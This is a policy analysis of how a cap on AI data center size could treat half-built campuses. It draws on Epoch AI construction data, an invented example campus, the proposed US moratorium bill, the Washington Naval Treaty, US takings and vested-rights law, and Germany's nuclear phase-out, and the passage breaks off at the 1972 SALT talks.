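# Treating AI data centers under construction when a limit on facility size takes effect

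## What a half-built AI campus is, and why a size cap needs a rule for it

An AI data center is a building, or a cluster of neighboring buildings, that houses specialized chips for training and running AI models. The biggest are campuses, single sites with several data center buildings that developers usually build and switch on one after another. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such sites through satellite images and permits, ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, first, with 1,246 megawatts (MW) of power for computing equipment. The 99 sites on its list could together draw 20.4 gigawatts (GW), almost twice the peak demand of New York City.

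A facility cap is a legal limit on the computing capacity or electric power of a single AI site. It is hard to apply on the day it takes effect because a large campus takes two years or more to finish and developers have many under way at once. Some buildings will be running that day. Others will have a roof but no chips, or foundations but no roof, or will exist only as an application at the county planning office.

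Governments have four broad options for these sites. They can stop all work above the cap, let developers finish the buildings they have started, protect every project whose developer has filed for permits, or freeze construction everywhere and settle the terms afterwards. The second and third options are forms of grandfathering, which means exempting what already exists or has begun from a new rule. Local governments that passed data center moratoria (temporary bans on new building or new permits) in 2025 and 2026 have had to make a version of this choice.

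### From empty land to running chips

A developer first secures land, zoning approval, building permits and, if the site will burn gas to generate its own power, an air permit. It also arranges a power supply, usually through an agreement with the local utility to connect to the grid. Crews then clear the ground, pour foundations and put up the shell, which is the walls and roof. Transformers and chillers go in next, followed by racks of chips, which technicians wire into a network. At that point the building counts as energized, meaning it is connected to electric power and able to run computers.

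The first campus of Stargate, OpenAI's program of giant data centers, went through these steps in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the start of land clearing to the end of May 2024. By late June 2025 the first of eight buildings had its chillers, and Oracle, which owns the chips, had begun delivering racks. Building 1 was running by late September 2025, 16 months after clearing began. Building 2 followed in December, Buildings 3 and 4 in May 2026, and Buildings 5 and 6 by September. Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around November 1, 2026. The whole campus took 29 months, and for the last 13 part of it was running while the rest was still under construction.

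*The Compute Coalition* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, says Abilene's first phase took thirteen months to build, while Epoch AI says sixteen. The difference is probably due to what counts as running, since the first racks arrived thirteen months after clearing started. Epoch AI notes that companies also differ on this, with some counting a site as running from its first power draw and others from its first working cluster of chips. A law that depends on whether a building is energized would have to choose one of these definitions.

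Phillips-Robins and colleagues at Carnegie estimate that a typical large US project takes 24 months to begin operating, or 18 if the developer generates power on site and 30 if it waits for the grid. Epoch AI's records average 13 and 25 months for the two cases, but the Carnegie estimates are higher because queues for grid connections are lengthening and the records may favor unusually fast projects. A 100 MW site is allowed another year to reach full capacity. The estimates exclude early land permitting and planning, so a project that has only filed an application is further from completion than these numbers suggest. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's timelines from construction to operation range from just over a year to about 3.6 years.

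ACEEE, a US energy efficiency research group, estimates that a data center takes one to two years to develop and that the power plants and lines serving it take far longer. Developers told the energy research firm BNEF that local permitting and grid connection delay them most, according to Latitude Media's *Are creative power deals actually speeding up development*.

The steps do not always happen in order, which matters for any rule that depends on one of them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that xAI ran gas turbines at its Colossus 1 site before regulators had issued formal air permits. Plans also change midway. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene after construction had begun, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, and Epoch AI now lists Microsoft as the expansion's owner and user.

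### What a campus costs, and when

Epoch AI estimates that each building at Abilene cost about $3.9 billion for 103 MW, and the whole campus $31.2 billion for 824 MW. A second Stargate campus, 20 km away in Shackelford County, is at an earlier stage. w.media's *Vantage Data Centers breaks ground on data center campus in Texas* (2025) reported that the developer, Vantage, had broken ground on ten buildings by December 2025 and expected the first to enter service in the second half of 2026. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* still showed no computing power online at the campus, which is planned to reach 1,400 MW and cost $53.0 billion.

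Both campuses work out to about $38 billion per GW, mostly for chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* used a somewhat higher total of $44 billion per GW of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for land, labor, the building shell, and electrical and cooling equipment. Since chips arrive last, a building can look complete from outside before the hardware that makes up about two-thirds of its eventual cost has been delivered.

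Even a temporary stop in construction costs money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100 MW US data center and found that a year's delay removes about $550 million of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value, compared with $441 million for a doubling of electricity prices. These figures depend on guesses about future chip rental prices, which they consider much less certain than their cost estimates. The model also assumes that chip purchases are delayed along with the opening, so a developer whose chips had already arrived when the order to stop came would presumably lose more.

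### What a facility cap would limit

A cap can limit electric power or computing capacity, and the choice affects which sites exceed it. Analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. In Epoch AI's ranking, the campus that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has more power than Abilene (1,037 MW against 824 MW) but less computing capacity (818,000 H100-equivalents against 1,019,000). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the single-site record for computing capacity doubles every seven months and the record for power every ten. Computing capacity grows faster because newer chips deliver more computing per megawatt. Shackelford's planned chips, for example, would deliver about twice as much per megawatt as Abilene's.

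A power cap lets computing grow as chips improve. A fixed cap on computing speed allows fewer megawatts with each new generation of chips, and an operator could exceed it just by putting new chips in an old building. A power cap also has to specify whether it counts the whole site or only the computing equipment. Cooling and other overhead push a site's total draw 20 to 50 percent above the power of its computing equipment, so a 400 MW limit on total draw would leave room for only about 270 to 330 MW of computers.

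*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight published proposals for international AI agreements and found only two with a hard limit on computing speed. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, sets the limit at 10^19 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) sets it at 10^20 FLOP/s. Both would also require a license at a hundredth of their limit.

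Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* apply Aguirre's number to the speed at which an AI system runs, with the total speed of the cluster as an approximation. The number is therefore not strictly a cap on a site, and several separate clusters on one campus might each stay under it. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, applied 10^20 to single data centers with fast internal networks, but it only required their owners to report, as Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains.

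These limits are far below what companies now build. Abilene performs about 2 × 10^21 operations per second, counted in the low-precision 8-bit arithmetic that Epoch AI uses, which is twenty times Aguirre's limit and two hundred times the limit in *A Narrow Path*. With Abilene's chips, reaching 10^20 operations per second takes roughly 41 MW and reaching 10^19 takes roughly 4 MW. Counting in 16-bit arithmetic would about double both power figures. Any one of Abilene's eight buildings would exceed either limit alone. If governments adopted limits like these, the main problem would be the campuses already running. Half-built sites become the main problem when the cap is close to the size of today's campuses.

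Other proposals restrict training and where chips can be, but do not cap the size of a site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would limit the total computation used to train a model. *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on that plan and would require new AI chips to go only to monitored data centers.

Rules for unfinished sites are hard to find in these sources. Aguirre's appendixes would have the US government ask companies to halt very large new training runs, but contain nothing on construction. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a set of notes on a draft treaty, comes closest. It would let large data centers stay where they are, in private hands and under inspection, and it accepts that the monitored sites may need more capacity. That implies that some building would continue under the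 treaty, but the notes do not specify which. Koopmanschap and Barten's catalog of policies from all eight proposals includes chip production caps and satellite surveillance, but nothing on construction in progress. The catalog covers enforcement, so it could have left out a transitional clause in one of the proposals.

This may be partly because these writers do not regard buildings as the danger. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation*, which Leahy and Alfour wrote for ControlAI, rejects a ban on new US data centers because it would not directly address the risks from AI. Anyone drafting a facility cap has to look elsewhere for examples, mainly to zoning law and arms control.

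### The four choices every rule must make

A rule for half-built sites needs a cut-off date on which officials judge a project's status. This date may fall before, on or after the day the cap takes effect, and a few months can make a large difference. Abilene had 206 MW running in mid-January 2026 and 618 MW by September 10.

The rule also needs a qualifying step, which a developer must complete by the cut-off date for the project to be protected. The step could be filing an application, which is cheap and happens early, or pouring foundations, which takes a permit and a crew. It could also be signing a contract for chips, which can commit more money than the building costs and can happen before the developer owns any land.

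Besides choosing between megawatts and computing speed as the measure, officials must decide whether a building counts at its planned size or only for the chips already in it, and where one site ends and the next begins. Epoch AI treats buildings with a common owner or operator as one data center if they lie within about 10 km of each other. By that rule of thumb, Abilene and Shackelford are two sites, and each would get its own allowance under a cap. A 25 km rule would make them one campus of more than 2 GW.

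Last, the rule must say what work may continue afterwards. Permission to finish a building's shell is of little use to a developer who may not install equipment in it. Regulators would also have to decide whether an operator may replace worn-out chips with faster ones, and whether protection lapses if the developer misses a completion deadline.

### One campus, five final sizes

Take an invented campus under a cap of 400 MW. The developer planned five buildings of 200 MW each, or 1,000 MW in all. The figures refer to computing equipment, the cap applies to the campus as a whole, and each building counts at its planned size. On the cut-off date the site looks like this:

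| Building | Construction | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| A | Running | All installed |
| B | Built, with power | Half installed, half on order |
| C | Finished shell | On order |
| D | Permit and foundations | None on order |
| E | Application filed, nothing more | On order |

Chips on order are those under contract that have not reached the site. E, in which chips are coming but there is nowhere to put them, could arise if operators sign longer contracts with chip designers, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect. Those contracts could fix delivery dates well before a building is ready.

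A and B total exactly 400 MW, so the rest of B's chips can be installed. The dispute is over the other 600 MW, in C, D and E. At Abilene's prices, those three would cost about $23 billion, or about $7.6 billion each, of which about $5.2 billion is for chips. C could be running in about five months, since Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to operation. D is probably a year or more away, and E further.

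The site's final size depends on the rule:

| Rule | Buildings that may run | Final size |
|---|---|---|
| All work above the cap stops | A, B | 400 MW |
| Physical work protects a building | A, B, C, D | 800 MW |
| A filed application protects a building | A, B, C, D, E | 1,000 MW |
| A chip order protects a building | A, B, C, E | 800 MW |
| A building needs both physical work and a chip order | A, B, C | 600 MW |

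A freeze has no row, because the final size would depend on the later talks.

Depending on the rule, the same cap allows a site of anywhere from 400 to 1,000 MW. Two of the rules allow 800 MW, but in different buildings. If physical work counts, the developer may finish building D, where it has paid for little more than concrete, and may buy $5.2 billion of chips for it after the cap takes effect. If chip orders count, the developer must stop D at its foundations but may start building E on an empty lot.

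Every rule except the strict one allows C, but only narrowly. If the developer had signed C's chip order a week after the cut-off date, the combined rule would have left the campus at 400 MW. A rule that let crews complete C but barred them from installing chips in it would also leave the campus at 400 MW, with two buildings running and C finished but empty.

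## The case for stopping construction on the day the cap begins

The strictest rule makes no allowance for work already done. When the cap begins, crews stop building above the limit, and the hypothetical campus stays at 400 MW, with a finished shell and a set of foundations left unused. The argument is that a cap exists to keep very large sites from running, and a building that opens a year after the cap begins adds as much computing power as it would have without one. On this view, money already spent may justify compensating the owner but not letting the owner finish.

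### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York put this view into a bill in March 2026. "We need a federal moratorium on AI data centers," Sanders said in his office's release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The stated purpose was to slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up." Ocasio-Cortez said Congress had a moral obligation to stop the expansion of data centers until it had a framework for the harm AI could do.

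The release does not mention half-built sites, but the bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, covers them. From the day of enactment, construction or upgrading of new or existing AI data centers "may not commence or proceed." The word "proceed" extends the ban to sites already under construction, and the bill has no exception for them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Ocasio-Cortez introduced in June with nine cosponsors, has the same clause.

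The ban covers any site used to develop or operate AI models "at scale," a phrase the bill does not define. It also covers any site that exceeds 20 MW of rated capacity or peak load and is designed for dense computing, meaning at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or liquid cooling. Peak load would presumably include cooling, so 20 MW leaves room for roughly 13 to 17 MW of computers. Abilene's computing equipment alone is about 40 times the 20 MW threshold. The bill counts adjoining sites under common ownership or control as one data center, including stationary equipment "such as server racks."

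For the invented campus, those definitions make the bill stricter than the strict row in the table. Building A and the half of B's chips already installed keep running, but crews may not install B's other half, because adding racks is construction or upgrading. Construction of C, D and E stops. The campus ends at 300 MW, which is 100 MW less than a 400 MW cap would allow with no grandfathering. About $13 billion worth of chips for B, C and E could not be installed on the site. The bill also leaves it unclear whether an operator may replace a failed chip, since an identical replacement looks like repair but a faster one looks like an upgrade.

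The ban has no end date and lasts until Congress passes laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, spread the economic gains to workers, and protect utility customers, the environment and local communities. One of those laws must also expressly end the ban. A developer with a half-finished building could not know how long the wait would be.

Support grew after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) describes a November 17 press conference at which members and members-elect urged passage of a moratorium. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, had called for one the week before, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek he agreed that AI companies should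 not pass infrastructure costs to ordinary electricity customers, but he called a national moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response." Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a moratorium risked "rationing access to digital services."

Another weakness is that the bill would apply whether or not other countries slow down. Its findings quote Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, as open to a pause or slowdown, but both men made their support conditional on other countries slowing down as well. The bill would bar exports of computing hardware for AI use to countries without comparable laws, which would hurt countries that depend on American chips much more than any that can make their own. The most important precedent for stopping half-finished work handled this problem differently.

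### Fifteen unfinished warships

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers that were the largest warships of the time. On November 12 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington on limiting them. Delegates probably expected a welcoming speech, but Hughes read out a plan that listed, ship by ship, what each of the three navies should scrap.

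The American program of 1916 called for 16 capital ships, and the yards had finished one. Hughes offered to scrap the other 15, which would have displaced a total of 618,000 tons. The government had spent more than $330 million on them, and some were from 60 to more than 80 percent built. In his speech, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), Hughes acknowledged that no one could abandon the programs without heavy loss. But he called the effort to escape sacrifices "futile" because, if the work went forward, "other ships will inevitably be built to rival them," and those would lead to still others.

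The argument depends on what rivals do. If no rival responds, finishing a half-built ship costs only the remaining 20 or 40 percent and yields a whole ship, so stopping looks wasteful. Hughes argued that the cost of finishing also includes the ships that other countries will build in response, and the ships then needed to answer those. For the same reason, he insisted that no power should make the sacrifice alone.

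This applies only partly to AI campuses. It applies well between countries, since a government that let its own developers finish several gigawatt campuses could hardly expect others to stop theirs. Within one country, a cap would stop rivals from responding to an exempted campus by building a bigger one, so they would not be drawn into a race. But the exempted owner would keep a lead for as long as the cap lasted, and competitors would have good reason to lobby for exemptions of their own.

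Hughes also needed a way to divide naval strength among the three countries, and here part-built ships did count. He proposed a ratio of 10 to 10 to 6 for the United States, Britain and Japan, but Japan wanted more than 60 percent. Hughes explained in a telegram that November, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, that his experts had taken each navy's existing tonnage and added "the extent of construction already effected" on ships in progress. By that count, he wrote, Japan's share was nearer 5 than 6. A ship 50 percent complete counted as half a ship of her size, according to a press cable of November 19, 1921, held by the National Library of New Zealand.

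So the Americans got credit for ships they then agreed to destroy. Whether an owner may finish something is a separate question from whether unfinished work should count when governments share out a limit. The method favored whoever had most under construction, which in 1921 was the United States. If governments divided a worldwide total of computing power in the same way, measuring progress by money spent, Building C, with its shell done and no chips, would count for at most 63 of its planned 200 MW. This is because chips make up about two-thirds of a building's cost. Such credit would have no use under a cap that limits only the size of each site, because there would be no total to divide among countries.

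For lighter ships, Hughes proposed letting navies finish any cruiser, destroyer, submarine or aircraft carrier whose keel they had laid by November 11, 1921, the day before he spoke. That date kept governments from laying keels in response to the speech and claiming protection for them. His plan therefore combined a full stop for the ships that mattered most with grandfathering for the rest.

The conference never agreed on total tonnages for cruisers and submarines. The resulting treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers, and the navies then competed by building cruisers up to that size. A facility cap is more like the cruiser rule than the battleship rule, because it limits the size of each site but not the number of sites a company may have. Even under the strictest treatment of half-built campuses, a developer could start again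 with several smaller ones. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would allow that only if the new campuses were very small.

### Mutsu and the exceptions that followed

The plan ran into trouble over one Japanese battleship, the Mutsu. Hughes had listed her as "launched," among seven new capital ships that Japan was to scrap along with ten older ones. Shipyards launch a hull long before the ship is ready, and fitting the engines, guns and armor can take another year or more. But the Japanese navy had launched the Mutsu on May 31, 1920, and commissioned her on October 24, 1921, 19 days before Hughes spoke. Japanese newspapers argued that she was in the same position as the one finished ship of the American program, which Hughes intended to keep.

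Japan probably did not speed up construction of the Mutsu to finish her before the conference. Hansard (1921), the record of the British Parliament, contains an official forecast from February 28 of that year that gave the middle of 1921 as her probable completion date. The United States did not sound out the other powers about a conference until July 8, so she was due to be finished before anyone had proposed the meeting, and she was some months late. The forecast doesn't rule out that the navy commissioned her with small jobs still to do, which would have been an easier way of hurrying.

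Japan accepted the ratio in December, but its chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, pleaded to keep the ship. Schoolchildren had donated part of the money for her, and people in Japan felt strongly about her. Hughes gave way on December 13 after a long meeting with Kato and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, as a cable in Papers Past's *The Naval Ratio* reported the next day.

Austen Chamberlain explained the consequences to the House of Commons on May 16, 1922 (Hansard, 1922). The Mutsu gave Japan two ships whose designers could use the lessons of the 1916 Battle of Jutland. The United States would have had only one, so it "felt bound" to finish two more. Britain, which had agreed to lay down no new capital ships, now had to build two to keep its place in the ratio.

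The final treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), contains each step in this sequence. Japan kept the Mutsu and gave up an old battleship, the Settsu. The United States could complete two ships of the West Virginia class but had to scrap the North Dakota and the Delaware once the new ships were ready. Britain could build two new ships of up to 35,000 tons and would then scrap four older ones. One concession to Japan thus led the treaty to allow four other modern battleships, two of which had not yet been laid down. In exchange for the five ships, the navies gave up seven older ones.

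Supporters of a strict rule can take this as a warning about exceptions. The case for the Mutsu was unusually good, and allowing her still led to exceptions for four more ships. If a regulator let one company finish building C because its shell was complete, a competitor with three complete shells could ask for the same, and a competitor with none could ask to build one.

The Mutsu case is weaker evidence against grandfathering than it first looks. The ship was in service, so even a rule that protected only finished ships should have spared her. The chain began with a mistake in classification, or at least a dispute about it, and an accurate list might have avoided it. The same dispute could easily arise over an AI building that has power and a few working racks when the cap begins, because companies already disagree about when a site counts as running. A government planning a strict rule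 would do well to inspect the sites and define "energized" before announcing anything.

The agreement also survived the episode. Of the 15 American ships that Hughes had offered to scrap, the Navy finished two, converted two and destroyed 11. A Navy report summarized in Time lists ten of the 11 by name. The eleventh was the Washington, which was about three-quarters built when work stopped. The Navy used her for target practice and sank her in November 1924.

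### Converting, scrapping or only stopping

The two conversions came from a clause meant to save money. Instead of scrapping them, each country could convert up to two ships into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, while other carriers were limited to 27,000. The United States used the clause for the Lexington and the Saratoga. Japan chose two battle cruisers, the Akagi and the Amagi, but an earthquake wrecked the Amagi, so it converted the battleship Kaga instead. The Akagi and the Kaga were among the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941.

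A clause that let governments recover part of their losses ended up providing some of the most powerful ships of the next war, though nobody at the conference could have been sure that carriers would soon matter more than battleships. The obvious equivalent for building C is to let the developer finish it as an ordinary data center, for storage or web hosting. That would recover much of the cost of the shell. It would also keep the power supply, the cooling and perhaps the operator in place, so a later switch to AI chips would require little more than delivering and installing them. A drafter who wanted to allow this conversion would need to limit what the building could support, for example by capping the power available to each rack.

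The treaty also defined "scrapped" precisely. Within six months of its taking effect, navies had to strip each condemned ship of its guns, fire-control instruments, ammunition and either its armor or its engines. Within eighteen months they had to sink it, break it up or convert it to a target. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill only halts work, and a facility cap could do the same. A halted site can restart quickly. Building C could be running about five months after crews returned, if its chips were still available. That may be acceptable, or even welcome, inside one country that expects to lift the ban. In an agreement between rival countries, each would have to worry that the other's idle shells were a few months from use, and they would almost immediately have to consider dismantling them.

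The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union involved a similar loss on a smaller scale. It let each country defend its capital and one field of long-range missiles. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr 2001) recounts that Congress had begun funding two missile-field sites, one near Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the other near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Grand Forks was much further along, so the Army abandoned Malmstrom when it was about a tenth complete. Part of a concrete radar building still stands there. Finishing Grand Forks proved a poor investment too, because Congress soon closed it.

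In both treaties the governments were giving up their own property and could decide for themselves whether the loss was worth it. Private companies own most AI campuses, and they can challenge a construction halt in court.

### Whether the government would have to pay

A 400 MW cap would cause a large but uneven loss at the invented campus. The developer has spent up to $2.4 billion on C, excluding chips, and far less on D. E has cost little more than the application. Chips for C and E cost another $10.4 billion, but the owner can recover some of that by canceling orders or reselling the chips. Resale is much easier under a cap than under the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, because operators of smaller sites could still buy the chips. The bill would stop nearly every large American buyer from installing them and restrict their sale abroad.

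The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation." An owner who wins a claim under this clause normally gets money, and the rule stays in force. Owners win most easily when officials physically seize property, and a rule that only restricts use is harder to challenge. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the government must usually pay if a rule leaves land with no economically valuable use. For lesser restrictions, courts use a test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978).

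Penn Central, a railroad company, owned Grand Central Terminal and wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 stories on top of it. New York's landmarks commission refused. The Court ruled for the city and told judges to weigh three things: the economic impact on the owner, how far the rule interferes with "distinct investment-backed expectations," and the character of the government's action. It also told them to look at the property as a whole. Penn Central therefore could not treat the air above the station as separate property that the city had taken. It still had a working station that earned a reasonable return.

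The owner of the invented campus is in much the same position. A and B are running and earning money, and C, D and E correspond to the tower that was never built. The owner would lose 600 of 1,000 planned megawatts, but the *Penn Central* opinion cited earlier cases in which owners got nothing after zoning cut the value of their land by 75 percent, or after a Los Angeles ordinance closed a brickyard and cut the land's value by 87.5 percent. A court would probably treat the campus as a single property, since its buildings share land, power lines and an owner. In *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017) the Court combined two neighboring lots on similar grounds.

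The second factor helps the owner more. Someone with permits and a complete shell has a far stronger expectation than someone who has only filed an application, so C has the best claim and E has almost none. The size of the loss also depends on who owns what. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and other companies have stakes in the buildings. If a company owned only C, the government could not count A and B as property the company still had. The company's loss would be close to total, although a finished shell with a power connection is rarely worthless. On the third factor, the government would argue that a cap is a general safety rule that applies to everyone and gives the state nothing. That argument would be weaker if the limit were set so that it affected only one or two companies.

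In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a temporary ban on building does not automatically require the government to compensate landowners. The agency had stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan, and owners of vacant lots argued that they had lost every use of their land for that time. The majority said that judges had to consider the whole life of the property, and that land keeps much of its value during a temporary ban because someone may build on it later. It added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism."

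This helps a government that pauses construction for a few months. It helps less with a ban that lasts until Congress passes several ambitious laws, because a judge might reasonably treat that ban as permanent. The reasoning about value also applies poorly to AI data centers. A vacant lot is as useful after 32 months as before, but the chips meant for C would by then be at least a generation behind. Earlier estimates imply that C's owner would lose about $1.1 billion per year of delay. Under the Court's test, a judge can count that loss as economic impact, but no owner has made this argument about an asset that becomes outdated so quickly.

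A US court would probably not require payment for D or E, and its decision on C could go either way. Congress could still choose to pay. Buying out C's building at cost would take at most $2.4 billion, much less than the chips are worth. But developers who expect full compensation have less reason to hold back before a cap.

### Foreign investors and the German reactors

Foreign owners may also be able to take the government to international arbitration, which thousands of investment treaties allow a company from one country to do against the government of another. Claimants usually argue that the government has in effect expropriated their investment or broken a promise of "fair and equitable treatment," which tribunals often read as protecting expectations the government encouraged.

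The closest American case is Keystone XL, an oil pipeline from Canada. President Biden revoked its permit in January 2021, when it was partly built. The owner, TC Energy, claimed more than $15 billion under the North American Free Trade Agreement. A tribunal dismissed the claim in 2024 because the agreement had ended before the revocation, so it never decided whether stopping a half-built project on policy grounds required payment. Under newer US treaties, ordinary, nondiscriminatory rules to protect health, safety or the environment rarely count as expropriation. For American campuses, the risk of such claims depends on which countries the investors come from. Japan's SoftBank and the Emirati fund MGX, two of Stargate's original backers, come from countries with which the United States has not had a treaty of this kind. Governments that have signed more of these treaties would face a greater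 risk, though countries that agreed on a cap together could also agree to bar such claims by one another's investors.

Germany's nuclear phase-out shows how expensive the issue can become, and it produced the most useful ruling for a data center campus whose construction is stopped. A 2002 law gave each German nuclear reactor a fixed amount of electricity that it could still produce before closing. In late 2010 a new government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. Within days of the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, the government suspended the extension. That summer parliament withdrew it and set a closing date for every reactor.

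E.ON, RWE and the Swedish-owned Vattenfall challenged the phase-out in the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld it on December 6, 2016. The judges held that there was no expropriation because the state had not acquired anything. They also rejected compensation for the extra years as such, since those had been a political grant and the companies had not earned them through their own investment. But they found the law unconstitutional in two respects. It kept some companies from using up their 2002 electricity allowances before the new closing dates, and it gave nothing to companies that had spent money on their plants between October 28, 2010, when parliament approved the extension, and March 16, 2011, when the government suspended it. Those companies had relied on a law designed to encourage that spending, and parliament had to provide some remedy.

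Vattenfall was also seeking more than €4 billion from Germany in arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty. In 2021 the government settled with all the operators for about €2.4 billion, including about €1.4 billion for Vattenfall, and the companies dropped their cases.

Under the German ruling, construction on a half-built campus would still have to stop, and the state would owe compensation only for spending it had encouraged. Eligibility depends on when the developer spent the money and what official policy was at the time. The Trump administration has pushed for more data centers, so a US government that reversed course would face a similar question about money spent in the meantime. Work on C's shell during the period of encouragement would qualify, but E's chip order would not if the developer signed it after the government had announced a change, even if the cap were still months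 away. The German court set its cutoff at the day of the suspension, more than four months before the new law took effect.

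## The case for letting started buildings be finished

A milder rule for data centers would extend the German court's concern for reliance by letting a developer who lawfully began a building before the cut-off date finish it and run it. Under this rule, only E would stop on the invented campus.

A good argument for letting started buildings be finished is that developers and lenders need to be able to trust permits. The developer asked for permission, received it and borrowed money based on it. If governments can withdraw permission halfway through, lenders will charge more interest on anything that needs a permit and takes years to build, including power plants and apartment blocks. The more common argument, that developers have already spent a lot of money, is weak because that spending doesn't make computing on that scale any safer.

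Half-finished sites also do little good for anyone. A town that has put up with two years of construction traffic for an unfinished site gets little of the tax revenue and few of the permanent jobs a finished one would bring. Under an international cap, letting the owner finish removes the worry about idle shells, because it settles how big the site will be.

The political argument is probably the strongest. Companies that are already building have the most to lose from a cap, and exempting buildings already under construction removes much of their reason to fight it. Zoning law in most US states has a roughly similar exemption, as did the first agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit offensive missiles.

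### What earns a vested right

A town can generally rezone an empty lot even the day after someone buys it. In most states, an owner gains a vested right to build under the existing zoning only after the government issues a valid permit, usually the final building permit. The owner must then do substantial work or take on substantial costs in good faith, relying on that permit. A minority of states instead protect owners from the day they apply for a permit.

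The building permit requirement can be harsh. In *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), the developer of a planned community on the California coast had zoning approval, a subdivision map and a grading permit for a 74-acre tract. It was putting in storm drains and streets in February 1973, when a state law began to require a separate coastal permit. Avco had spent about $2 million, owed another $740,000 and was losing about $7,000 a day. The California Supreme Court held that it had no vested right because it had not obtained a building permit.

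New York's highest court reached the opposite result in *Town of Orangetown v. Magee* (1996), where the developer had a permit. The developer had spent about $4 million preparing a site for a large industrial building when the town, under pressure from residents, revoked the permit and changed the zoning. The court upheld damages of more than $5 million and an order restoring the permit. Restoring the permit is a stronger remedy than American owners usually get in a takings case, because the owner may go on building.

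Courts differ on what counts as "substantial." Some require construction and don't count the price of the land or the architect's fees. Others accept binding contracts. In *Clackamas County v. Holmes* (1973), the Oregon Supreme Court compared the spending so far with the expected cost of the whole project. The Holmeses had bought farmland for a chicken processing plant and paid for a well, power lines and other preparations before the county rezoned the land. They had spent about $33,000, or 7 to 8 percent of the plant's expected cost of more than $400,000, and they won.

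Lawyers call this the ratio test, but the court made the ratio only one factor. It also told judges to consider whether the owner knew of the proposed zoning before starting, whether the spending would be useless for any other purpose, and what kind of project it was. Leveling the land, drilling test holes and talking to contractors were not enough.

For an AI building, the ratio depends on whether the total includes the chips. Suppose the developer has spent $170 million on D's site work and foundations. That is 7 percent of the $2.4 billion cost without chips, close to the share the Holmeses had spent, but only 2 percent of the $7.6 billion cost with them. For C, the ratio is 100 percent without chips and about 32 percent with them.

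Oregon's Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Friends of Yamhill County v. Board of Commissioners* (2011). Voters had cut back development rights in 2007 and spared only owners who had a vested right on December 6 of that year, so counties had to judge many unfinished projects by their status on that day. One owner had spent money preparing a subdivision. The court held that the county had to include the probable cost of the houses in the project's total cost. By the same reasoning, a data center's total cost would include its chips, since it is of little use without them, as a subdivision is without houses. C would probably still qualify, but D would be doubtful.

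The requirement of a valid permit could also matter, because developers sometimes build first and get the permits later, as xAI did with its gas turbines. Under the majority rule, work done that way would normally give them no right to finish.

Vested rights are mostly a matter of state law, and courts developed them against towns and counties. Congress could override them, leaving developers with the constitutional claims that *Penn Central* governs. A federal cap would therefore let started buildings be finished only if lawmakers wrote that in. Courts also make an exception for danger, and judges in California have accepted that a government may override a vested right when the project would menace public health or safety. A town that dislikes warehouses can rarely show such a danger, but a government that capped AI sites to prevent a catastrophe would be claiming one, and it would have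 trouble explaining why C's finished roof should matter.

### Silos and submarines in 1972

The Soviet Union was adding long-range missiles quickly when it began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the United States in 1969. The Americans had stopped at 1,054 land-based launchers. By 1972 American intelligence counted 1,618 Soviet launchers, about 90 of them unfinished. Hughes had asked navies to destroy half-built ships, but Nixon's negotiators asked the Soviets only to stop starting new silos.

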